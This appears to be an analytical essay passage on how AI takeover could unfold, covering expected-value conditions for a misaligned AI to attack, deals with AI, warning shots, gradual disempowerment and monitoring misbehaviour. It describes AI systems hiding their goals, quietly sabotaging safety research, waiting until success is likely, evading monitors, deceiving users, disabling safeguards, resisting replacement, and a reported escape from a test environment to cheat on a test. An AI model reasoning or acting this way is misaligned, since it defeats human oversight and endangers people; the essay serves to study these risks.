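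*q* × *W* + (1 − *q*) × *F* > *B*

If *W* is 100, *F* is −20 and *B* is 10, the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 25%. If success is certain, *F* doesn't matter, and the AI should attack whenever *W* is greater than *B*.

Older arguments about AI risk mostly assume that a takeover would be this easy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, but which takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this story makes most sense if nothing stands in the AI's way. If the AI is already 99% sure of its paperclip, and would lose it in a failed takeover, then an attempt with less than a 99% chance of success lowers its chance of having one. Similarly, many people would like to have a billion dollars or to be president, but few start a company or run for office, because trying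 takes a lot of effort and usually fails.

Other AIs would attempt a takeover even if it were very unlikely to succeed. Carlsmith contrasts the one-paperclip AI with one that wants as many paperclips as possible. The second AI might make a dozen in training before its developers notice and correct it, or 10^70 after a takeover, so even a one in a trillion chance of the larger number is worth vastly more to it than the dozen. It is an open question whether real AI systems would have goals like that. Companies may want AI that pursues ambitious projects, but a project that ends in a year would not give an AI a reason to want the resources of whole galaxies.

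The incentive also depends on how far into the future the AI's concerns extend. An AI that cares only about the next six months has no reason to prepare for an escape that will take a year, although very fast progress could make the escape possible within six months. The share of power the AI would get matters too. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a second-tier company's AI foresees a general AI uprising in a few years, but so many other AIs will be competing for power by then that it might end up with very little.

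It is also harder to rely on an AI's scruples when taking power is easy. An extremely capable AI with hundreds of routes to power may find one that its training against lying and killing doesn't cover. If an AI has only one or two routes, and they require deceiving people, even a fairly crude aversion to deception may stop it.

A recent mathematical model, from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov 2026), still assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. An AI earns a fixed reward at every step, but people may shut it down at any time. It can give up some reward once to take control, after which nobody can stop it. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, and each step's reward worth 1% less than the previous one's, cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward and takeover about 99. The AI should therefore attack if it has to give up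 less than about 49 steps of reward to do so. Because every attempt succeeds, the AI gains nothing by waiting, so it either attacks immediately or never does.

Saklakov concludes that even a modest risk of shutdown gives a far-sighted AI a strong incentive to attack. That conclusion changes if attacks can fail. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, it would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer attacking to cooperating, even if attacking had no other downside. Early human-level systems would probably have a much lower chance.

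### Alternatives to a takeover

An AI with poor prospects of taking over may have better options than gambling on an early takeover attempt or hiding its goals. It could say openly what it wants, persuade people to share its tastes, or work for money and spend it on its goals. Most people hold values that the rest of the world doesn't share, and they promote them in these ways. War is expensive, and other AI systems with their own goals would have reason to resist a conqueror.

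Openness is risky for a misaligned AI mainly because companies retrain or replace systems that reveal unwanted goals, so most of the misaligned AIs left would soon be ones that hide their goals. War may also do less damage to an AI than to a country. Modern conquest destroys factories and kills the skilled people who run them, but an AI that can copy its best workers and rebuild quickly would lose much less. Both points are persuasive for a system that is close to being able to win, but one with a 1% chance may still do better with influence over a few million users.

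Companies could make cooperation more attractive to a misaligned AI by paying for it. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical AI, CoCo-Q, that automates software engineering in March 2028. It wants power but knows it cannot win, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research. It never attempts a takeover, but its successor, deployed that December, eventually takes over. Redwood proposes offering an AI like CoCo-Q a donation to a foundation that would represent its interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and help make later systems safe. Most of the money would stay invested until people had good enough tools to check whether the AI had kept its word.

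In the first model, a deal raises *b*. If an AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a guaranteed 2% share is better for it than attempting a takeover. But if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will keep their promise, they have to promise more than 10%, and very generous promises are harder to believe. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that MacAskill has also argued that a misaligned AI might prefer a deal. Deals work best with AIs that are too weak to take over and that want something people can easily provide. Once an AI has a 40% chance of success, people may be unable to offer it enough unless its wants are easy to satisfy.

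All of this assumes that the AI reasons well about its situation. The earliest systems able to attempt a takeover may not, and some would probably act too soon while others waited too long. An AI with even a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly have to reason well about computers, politics and war. It is less clear that it would reason well about decisions involving its own future versions, because its training may not have made it good at those.

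### Would the first serious attempt fail?

A warning shot is a visible but survivable event that reveals dangerous AI behaviour. Many people who expect gradual progress also expect warning shots, because they think incompetent takeover attempts are likely to come before competent ones.

Gradual progress in AI does not guarantee that failed takeover attempts will precede a successful one. A successful takeover requires at least three skills: overpowering people, deceiving them, and judging whether one is strong enough to win. All three could improve smoothly, but if AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they can overpower people, none will try until it is likely to succeed. Similarly, sailors whose discontent grows slowly for months have every reason to hide it until they are strong enough to take the ship, so the captain sees no failed mutiny before the successful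 one.

A researcher who disputed this argument in an online debate accepted that there might never be a failed attempt to take over the world, but he thought smaller failures would come first and would be enough to make people more careful. He gave rough probabilities, assuming that AI progress has no sudden jumps and that the problem is still unsolved when AI systems become capable of each kind of harm.

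| Warning shot | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
| Behaviour comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up a building after hiding the plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to stage coups in several countries at once | 20% |

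The 20% was mostly an allowance for how hard the future is to predict. He also left out attempts that other AI systems defeat, because people would have lost meaningful control by then. Both sides therefore expected small warnings and doubted there would be a very large one, but they disagreed about whether the small ones would change much.

The number of AI systems could matter more than how well a typical one reasons. In the blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) simulated a thousand hostile AIs that each estimate how many years they need to prepare before attacking. The correct answer is ten years, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident AI moves first. With only ten AIs, it most often came after about 7.5 years.

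If each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that none attacks too early halves with each additional AI, to one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten. titotal also tried a version in which better AIs appear over five years, with shorter preparation times and smaller errors. The median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

The result depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. A million copies of one model would probably make the same estimate, so the number of independent estimates is closer to the number of different models than to the number of copies. An AI that knew its own estimate was unreliable might also wait until it had a very large margin of safety. And the first AI to attack would be the worst forecaster, which may be equally bad at attacking, so its attempt might look more ridiculous than alarming. titotal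 thinks people could dismiss one such attack but would take a series of steadily stronger ones seriously. Even so, the simulation shows a real weakness in the mutiny argument, because a single AI that acts too early can expose the others.

The way companies now develop AI also makes warning shots more likely than the older theory suggested. They retrain and replace models frequently, so a misaligned model has less reason to expect its goals to survive until takeover is possible, and so less reason to wait. Abilities are uneven, so a model could be brilliant at breaking into computers and still misunderstand how a government would respond. Several developers are building different systems, so there are more chances for one of them to misjudge its situation. Progress may also stall for a while at a level where AI can do serious harm but cannot take over. However, by the same reasoning about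 incentives, an AI that is confident of passing its goals on to the next generation can still wait.

Some warnings can come from AIs that have no plan to take power. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, used the term "warning shot" for an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test.

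### Would a warning shot change anything?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people would make good use of a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and correct them, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot find the fault this way, and instead retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

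Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the warnings to be unclear, because the damage AI does will not grow in proportion to its abilities. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape, and the public has mostly not reacted. Each new incident is only slightly worse than the last, so it draws little attention. A disaster large enough to shock everyone would have to come from an AI too weak to take over, and companies could then argue that the remedy is a smarter AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, they might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

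Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example is Covid-19, which some scientists suspect began with a laboratory accident. Most research that makes viruses more dangerous continued, though even a small chance of such an origin might have seemed enough reason to ban it. But shocks can also produce enormous reactions. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power across much of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that after September 11 the United States invaded Iraq, a largely unrelated country. Some officials had wanted to invade beforehand and used the opportunity. On this evidence, a warning shot would probably lead to some action, and what people had prepared in advance would largely determine what they did.

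*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out what an event would need in order to produce useful limits on AI. It has to happen, and early enough for people to respond. It should be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. The essay then applies most of these conditions to several possible events:

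| Event | What helps | What might prevent a useful response |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic made with AI's help | It would be sudden and terrifying | Nobody may be able to prove AI's role, and people may want more AI for medicine |
| A cyberattack on vital services | People feel it at once, and investigators can often detect AI's involvement | Attacks are already familiar, and companies can offer AI as the defence |
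| Armed robots used against civilians | The pictures would be shocking | People get used to each small step, and may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| A leap in military AI | Officials would see its power directly | They would probably want more of it |

The essay concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. That is reasonable for these four cases, but in all of them people are using AI for their own purposes. If an AI were caught trying to seize power for itself, it would be much harder to blame anyone else, and using more AI would be a less obvious remedy. The essay lists escaped AI systems and narrowly prevented escapes among the cases still to examine.

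Preparation could make smaller warnings more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, proposes a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts list the behaviours that would signal a loss of control, such as an AI secretly pursuing its own goals, and then record which have occurred. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for people to dismiss each new incident as normal, and for researchers to exaggerate weak evidence. Such exaggeration would make researchers less credible when a serious warning came.

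Forecasters have rated serious damage from AI as more likely than an event that makes AI companies change course. In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was an 80% chance of a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a small market on the prediction site Manifold, asked whether a single event would make several leading AI companies turn sharply towards safety work. In December 2025, it stood at 18%. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Manifold's traders were considering about ten months and Metaculus's forecasters seven years. If there were an 18% chance every ten months, the total chance over six years would be roughly 75%. Neither question required the AI to be seeking power, and a company can put more effort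 into safety without slowing down.

One forecaster estimated the chance that a warning shot would make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. He gave a 75% chance that a significant one occurs, 50% that people working on AI risk have a good plan ready, 35% that they have enough influence to get it carried out, and 5% that the plan then changes the outcome. The product is about 0.7%, which he considered high for any single way of reducing the risk. All four figures were quick guesses, and the last matters most because if the plan worked half the time, the total would be nearly 7%.

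## What would a quiet passage look like?

If no warning shot comes, or people don't act on one, the interim period may look calm for years. That calm could have three causes. Change may be slow enough for people and institutions to absorb. Companies and governments may manage fast change well. Or people may be losing control of the world while their lives improve, so hardly anyone objects.

Slow change, managed change and hidden danger would look much the same to someone reading about rising incomes and better medicine. Hidden danger differs from the other two in that people lose the ability to correct mistakes, and no event shows when they lost it.

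### The gentle singularity

The best-known case for a calm passage comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that takeoff has already started and is so far much less weird than one would expect. The singularity is an older name for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict.

His explanation is that people get used to each step before the next one comes. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they are asking when it will write a novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He thinks people will find new work, because they care what other people do and don't care much about machines. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would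 think many of today's jobs were fake, yet the people doing them find them important.

Altman expects the technology to advance quickly, but he thinks living through it will probably seem "impressive but manageable", because exponential growth looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. He imagines AI doing ten years of research in a year or even a month, and robots that build more robots once people have made the first million.

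If AI's ability doubles every year, each year brings the same relative step as the last. But institutions need time to react, however familiar the steps feel. Suppose a country takes four years to notice a problem, pass a law and enforce it. If AI doubles in ability every year, it will be 16 times as capable when the law takes effect as when the problem appeared. If it doubles every three months, it will be about 65,000 times as capable. People could find every new model unsurprising and still live under rules written for a very different technology. Mowshowitz adds in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that being used to AI partly means ignoring it.

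Altman's prediction about daily life has held up well so far. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and not much about the world changed. OpenAI expects daily life to go on feeling "surprisingly constant" because people's habits have so much inertia. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, Altman had once expected the software business to open up to newcomers soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but people kept using the same tools. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him calling such inertia "probably a good feature of human society".

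Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* notes that Altman has an obvious interest in reassuring people, but is somewhat sympathetic to his view because major technologies usually take a while to raise productivity. A more serious problem for his view is that inertia slows the use of AI much more than it slows AI research. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it immense. While that gap is growing, things are calm partly because people have postponed changes, and those changes could arrive together if AI gets good at fitting itself into workplaces.

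It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against a gentle singularity, because if one can begin while people are in charge and life seems normal, almost any new AI ability could be a sign of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman announced in July that the singularity had arrived, days after OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that the models had not set their own goals, could not sustain themselves, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down.

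### Fast change under management

Altman's essay sets the condition that developers first solve the alignment problem, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gives social media feeds as an existing example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

This condition is more prominent in Altman's later statements. In December 2025 he told a television audience that the rate of change worried him and that people needed time to adapt (Fortune, 2025). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defended OpenAI's policy of releasing ever more capable systems in stages, so that society can understand and absorb each level. "Society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time," he wrote. He also expected periods when companies and governments would have to solve serious problems together before going further. By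 September he was calling the next generation of models "sobering", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*, and he suspected that progress on safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved from then on.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman (November 30, 2026), goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

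In seventeen months, the leading advocate of a gentle passage went from expecting one to arguing that companies must agree on rules to bring it about. The revised view is more plausible but also more demanding. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that if superintelligence develops and spreads faster than society can adapt in the normal way, typical regulation will not be able to do much either. Managing the change would then require close cooperation between companies and several governments, and most of that cooperation has yet to begin.

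Staged releases also teach people only about the systems they have seen. A trouble-free release is good evidence that the next will go well if the two systems are similar, but much weaker evidence if the next system can do AI research by itself or the current one is hiding its aims.

### Getting what we can measure

The first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people might lose control in a slow-rolling catastrophe, without any upheaval. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". His argument starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. A company can measure whether it has persuaded a customer more easily than whether it has helped the customer find out what is true.

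AI widens this difference because developers train it by trial and error, which requires a score. AI systems therefore get very good at raising profits, reducing complaints and improving reported satisfaction. For a while these results are real, and people hand over more decisions. Later the scores begin to misrepresent what they were supposed to measure. Reported crime falls because victims stop reporting it, and investors grow richer on paper while losing any real say over what their companies do.

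People notice some of this and correct the measures. But each correction requires them to understand increasingly complicated systems, with advice from AI that has learned to please them. Eventually human reasoning has little influence on where society goes. People never all agree that things have gone wrong. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

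In a quiet passage, for example, AI could accidentally change people's minds on a huge scale. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that accidental persuasion worries him more than an intentional takeover. A chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people could nudge them all slightly in one direction without anything being wrong in any single conversation.

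The main reason to doubt Christiano's story is that people often repair bad measures. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, but the company later changed it to learn from what viewers thought of the videos. People with fairly well-aligned AI could also use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage. On that view, a half-controlled world would not last, and people would either recover control or lose nearly all of it.

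Critics also ask what would make the loss permanent if no AI was seeking power. Christiano answered on AXRP in 2021 that once AI systems do nearly everything and are collectively much more powerful than people, people have no alternative to them, and almost everyone who is doing anything in the world does not want to go back. Most of that "everyone" would be AI, so his answer explains the permanence only by assuming that the AI systems would resist being replaced. The quiet story therefore depends on AI having aims of its own more than it first appears to.

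A quiet passage may also be short. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said that the period he described could be pretty brief for an onlooker, and that AI with control of robot armies might follow within something like a year. He also thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Hobbhahn (2025) writes in *Catastrophe through Chaos* that the quiet version used to be close to his default picture of failure, but that his default is now tense and chaotic.

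### When firms and states no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI plotted against them. Their explanation starts with why companies and governments serve people. They do so partly because people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states cannot run without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

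For companies, the argument goes like this:

1. Today companies need people both as workers and as customers. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns a wage too.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Developers can copy it at will, while a human expert takes years to train. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not.
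3. People see this coming and invest less in skills that AI will soon have, and so do their employers. That makes AI more necessary.
4. Wages shrink, and with them the money that households have to spend. Strikes and boycotts lose their force. Companies earn more by supplying the owners of AI, or other automated companies, than by supplying ordinary people.

A similar argument applies to governments. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives his own views, Ball (2026) writes that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers and police who would obey, officials who would turn up for work, and workers who would pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres supply the revenue, a government no longer needs a bargain with the whole of society.

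A government's source of revenue affects how much pressure a strike can put on it. Suppose a government gets 80% of its income from taxes on wages, and a general strike halves wages. It loses 40% of its income and has to negotiate. If wage taxes supply only 5% of its income, the same strike costs it 2.5%. Such a government also has less financial reason to fund schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated citizens add little to its revenue.

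These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Governments can use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that decision-makers who resist the pressure will lose out to those who give in, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

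The milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, is the one that would stay quiet. People get richer through shares, benefits or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people control 99% of the economy and AI systems 1%, and that the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%. After about twenty years each controls half, and people are almost 80% richer than at the start. Ten years later they are richer by another third, but they control less than a tenth. Household income figures look good throughout. The prosperous years before the disaster in *AI 2027* are similar, except that an AI in that scenario is deliberately waiting.

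In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing become hard to afford even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. The passage would no longer be quiet, but by then people might have few means of resisting.

### Would aligned AI or the law protect people?

If AI systems do what their users want, they could warn people that they are losing influence and help them do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. A company's AI may correctly advise that replacing staff is best for the company, and a rival's AI may give the same advice. Both AIs are aligned with their users, but together they produce a result many of those users would not have chosen.

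That reply holds if AI only advises one client at a time. It is weaker if AI also makes it easy for millions of people to negotiate and enforce an agreement. Much would then depend on who can afford the AI, because a person with no wages may have a much less capable advocate than a large company. This is one reason for Altman's proposal to distribute superintelligence widely. In August 2026 he warned of a future in which a few companies or people control AI and everyone else loses their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

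The other main objection is that people would still hold legal power, since shareholders would own the companies and voters could tax them. Ball answers with James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" do not stop those who want power. People can be losing power while elections continue, because a right has little effect unless somebody enforces it. So far, people have done the enforcing, and they could refuse an unjust order. Ball proposes balancing powers against one another so that no company or government can dominate the rest.

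Ball shows that legal rights could become empty, but not that they would. Pensioners no longer supply much labour, yet governments in most democracies take great care not to offend them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one while drawing a large income from it. Both cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. However, in both cases people still staff the police, the courts and the civil service, so we cannot infer from either what would happen if they did not.

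*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual takeover assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is questionable because people who lose their jobs and status can still vote, protest and obstruct the building of data centres for some time. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to spread into politics and weaken such resistance. But unless people were compensated well or affected only a few at a time, the early stages would probably be turbulent, whether or not the protests succeeded.

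### Jobs and productivity in 2026

The early stages should be visible in employment figures, but so far the signs are faint. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

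That pattern fits the idea that companies stop training beginners before AI can replace experienced staff. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the Canadian decline.

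AI has had little visible effect on national productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Yet AI advanced quickly in the same year, as GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results and Anthropic's faster pace of development show.

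AI can progress rapidly while economy-wide totals remain unremarkable, partly because the workers and tasks affected are a small share of the whole economy. If young workers in the most exposed jobs would otherwise hold 2% of all jobs, a 19% shortfall among them comes to about 0.4% of employment. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 5% of working hours, output per hour rises by about 2.6%. Spread over five years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

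Speeding up one task may also just move the delay to the next one. In research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Finally, very few people work on making AI more capable. A company with 10,000 employees accounts for about one in 16,000 American workers. Even if AI made all of them ten times as productive, the direct effect on national output per hour would be tiny. A software intelligence explosion could therefore run for months before showing up in these statistics, unless companies released the results quickly.

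One measure of US workers' share of income has fallen, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60% uses a broader measure of labour income, so the two are not directly comparable. Labour's share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and one low year is weak evidence of a permanent decline.

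### Telling the three apart

Income and employment could look healthy in all three cases, so an observer couldn't use them to tell the cases apart. A falling number of incidents wouldn't be enough either. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that sometimes fake data or steal money. Companies train them not to, and the number of known incidents plummets. An optimist extrapolates the trend and concludes that a large enough model will never cause an incident. A sceptic replies that the systems may have become more patient and better at avoiding detection. More alarming signs do appear later in the story, but by then AI is improving too fast for anyone to respond.

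The difficulty comes down to a simple relation:

Incidents seen = incidents that happen × share that people detect

Suppose an AI misbehaves 1,000 times in a year and people detect 500 of the incidents. After more training, they detect only 50. The AI may have become safer, with 100 incidents and the same rate of detection. Or there may still be 1,000 incidents, of which people now detect only 5%. To find out which, testers can plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. If the monitors still catch half, the improvement is probably real. But planted misbehaviour may be cruder than what a capable AI would do to avoid being caught. Testers also can't learn from this method how an AI will behave once people are no longer in charge.

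Several other observations would help:

| What to observe | Slow change | Managed change | Hidden danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of research inside AI companies | Close to the past trend | Far above it, with pauses when tests fail | Far above it, with few pauses |
| Planted misbehaviour | Monitors catch a steady share | Monitors catch a steady share, and companies hold back models that evade them | Monitors catch less with each new model |
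| Important decisions | People can explain them unaided | Independent experts can check them with AI's help | Only AI can explain or check them |
| Falling wages | Rare, or other work replaces them | People gain ownership or enforceable rights in exchange | People receive payments that others can withdraw |
| Switching AI off | Inconvenient | Costly, but people have done it successfully | Nobody dares to try, or attempts fail |

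The available evidence on the pace inside AI companies already points away from simple slow change. There is a little evidence that the change is being managed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that one company could still stop its own work for a short time, which is much easier than withdrawing AI from a bank, an army or a tax office that has come to depend on it.

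Governments could try that on a small scale. A tax office might work without its AI systems for one week a year and record how much work it failed to do. If that amount grew each year and fewer staff remembered how to do the work, the office would be losing its ability to go back to working without AI, even if taxpayers were happier with the service than before.

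## What would make the period turbulent?

The interim period could become chaotic even if no AI tries to seize power. Fast progress would give companies, armies and criminals new abilities within a few years of one another, and leave everyone less time to decide how to respond. People could make a series of defensible decisions and still end up in a war, or with AI systems they cannot control.

### No single failure to blame

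Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes such an outcome in *Catastrophe through Chaos*. It is his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, though he thinks AI development could also go very well.

In the scenario, AI companies' alignment methods work well enough to make AI enormously valuable, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. AI agents regularly make mistakes, and some deceive their users or try to switch off their safeguards. A few of these failures kill people. Each time, the benefits clearly outweigh the harm, so companies keep using the system and build the next one. Hobbhahn thinks they would be right about the early systems, but the danger comes from the more capable ones that follow.

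He expects the step from AI that can automate nearly all knowledge work to superintelligence to take between six months and three years. At that pace, people would keep a lot of influence but be under intense pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another, because researchers change employers and new methods leak. Soldiers and intelligence officers help guard the companies but have not taken them over, so it is unclear who is in charge. No government has a plan of last resort.

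Five dangers grow at about the same time once AI makes people perhaps ten times as productive at almost every job. Rival states could go to war. A country or a terrorist group could use AI to cause a pandemic. One company could become too powerful for any government to control, or one country could dominate all the others. Or the AI could escape everyone's control. Whichever happens, the people involved blame somebody else. A company might say that it had to race because another country was racing, or that it would have stopped if the military had let it.

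If each of the five dangers independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 41%. Even eliminating one danger completely would only lower the total to 34%. Halving all five would lower it to 23%. Hobbhahn finds the scenario unsatisfying for this reason, since he would rather have one problem to concentrate on. He wants more people to switch to "triage mode" as the evidence for rapid progress grows, and to choose work that could reduce the risk within about a year.

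But haste and rivalry worsen all five dangers, so they have more of a common cause than Hobbhahn suggests. Anything that gave people more time would reduce all five. The scenario is also hard to test, since almost any disaster would fit it. Two of its assumptions are easier to check: that no company would pause voluntarily, and that no accident would seem bad enough to justify drastic action. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to both.

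### A century of decisions in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of new technology within a decade. To show how that would affect decision-making, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

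Acceleration would be uneven, because people would still need to sleep, read and persuade one another, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare uneven acceleration to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held its main meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

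MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments that would force large, hard-to-reverse decisions "grand challenges". AI takeover is one. Others are new weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms; ways for a small group to seize power or fix its values permanently; the rights of digital minds, if AI systems turn out to deserve any; claims to resources in space; and damage to public reasoning. They also include sudden abundance and challenges nobody has foreseen. Many of these problems would reach the same few ministers and officials, so a government that could have handled any one of them might do badly with several at once.

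People could postpone some of these decisions until an aligned superintelligence can advise them, but that would not help with a weapon developed before then. It would also be too late for some agreements. Countries may be willing to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterward.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the quality of decisions would fall behind the pace of events, because people would ultimately still have to understand and agree to those decisions. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall. AI advisers could speed up good decisions, and faster medical research would save many lives.

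### Rivalry and misuse

Time pressure is worse when each competitor thinks that stopping would only help the others. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes the policy writer Samuel Hammond, who thinks several US companies are close to automating all their AI research. Hammond says these companies describe themselves as unprepared for what would follow. But he says they feel caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped.

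Hammond adds that human slowness used to provide an automatic safety margin. Months passed between models, which gave researchers time to test each one and everyone else time to repair their defences. Those gaps have been shrinking. Hammond extended a straight line through recent release dates and got a new leading model almost every day by January 2027, though he doubted that daily releases would make sense. Release dates are also weak evidence of how much each model improves.

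The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees that this is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that a company should stop even if it does so alone, because that would also make it easier for others to stop. As he says, whether he is right depends on the level of risk. In a hypothetical case with two equal companies, each gets half of the benefits if both race and there is no catastrophe. If one stops, it still gets 30%, and the risk of catastrophe halves.

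| Risk if both race | Expected share from racing | Expected share from stopping alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 28.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 21% |

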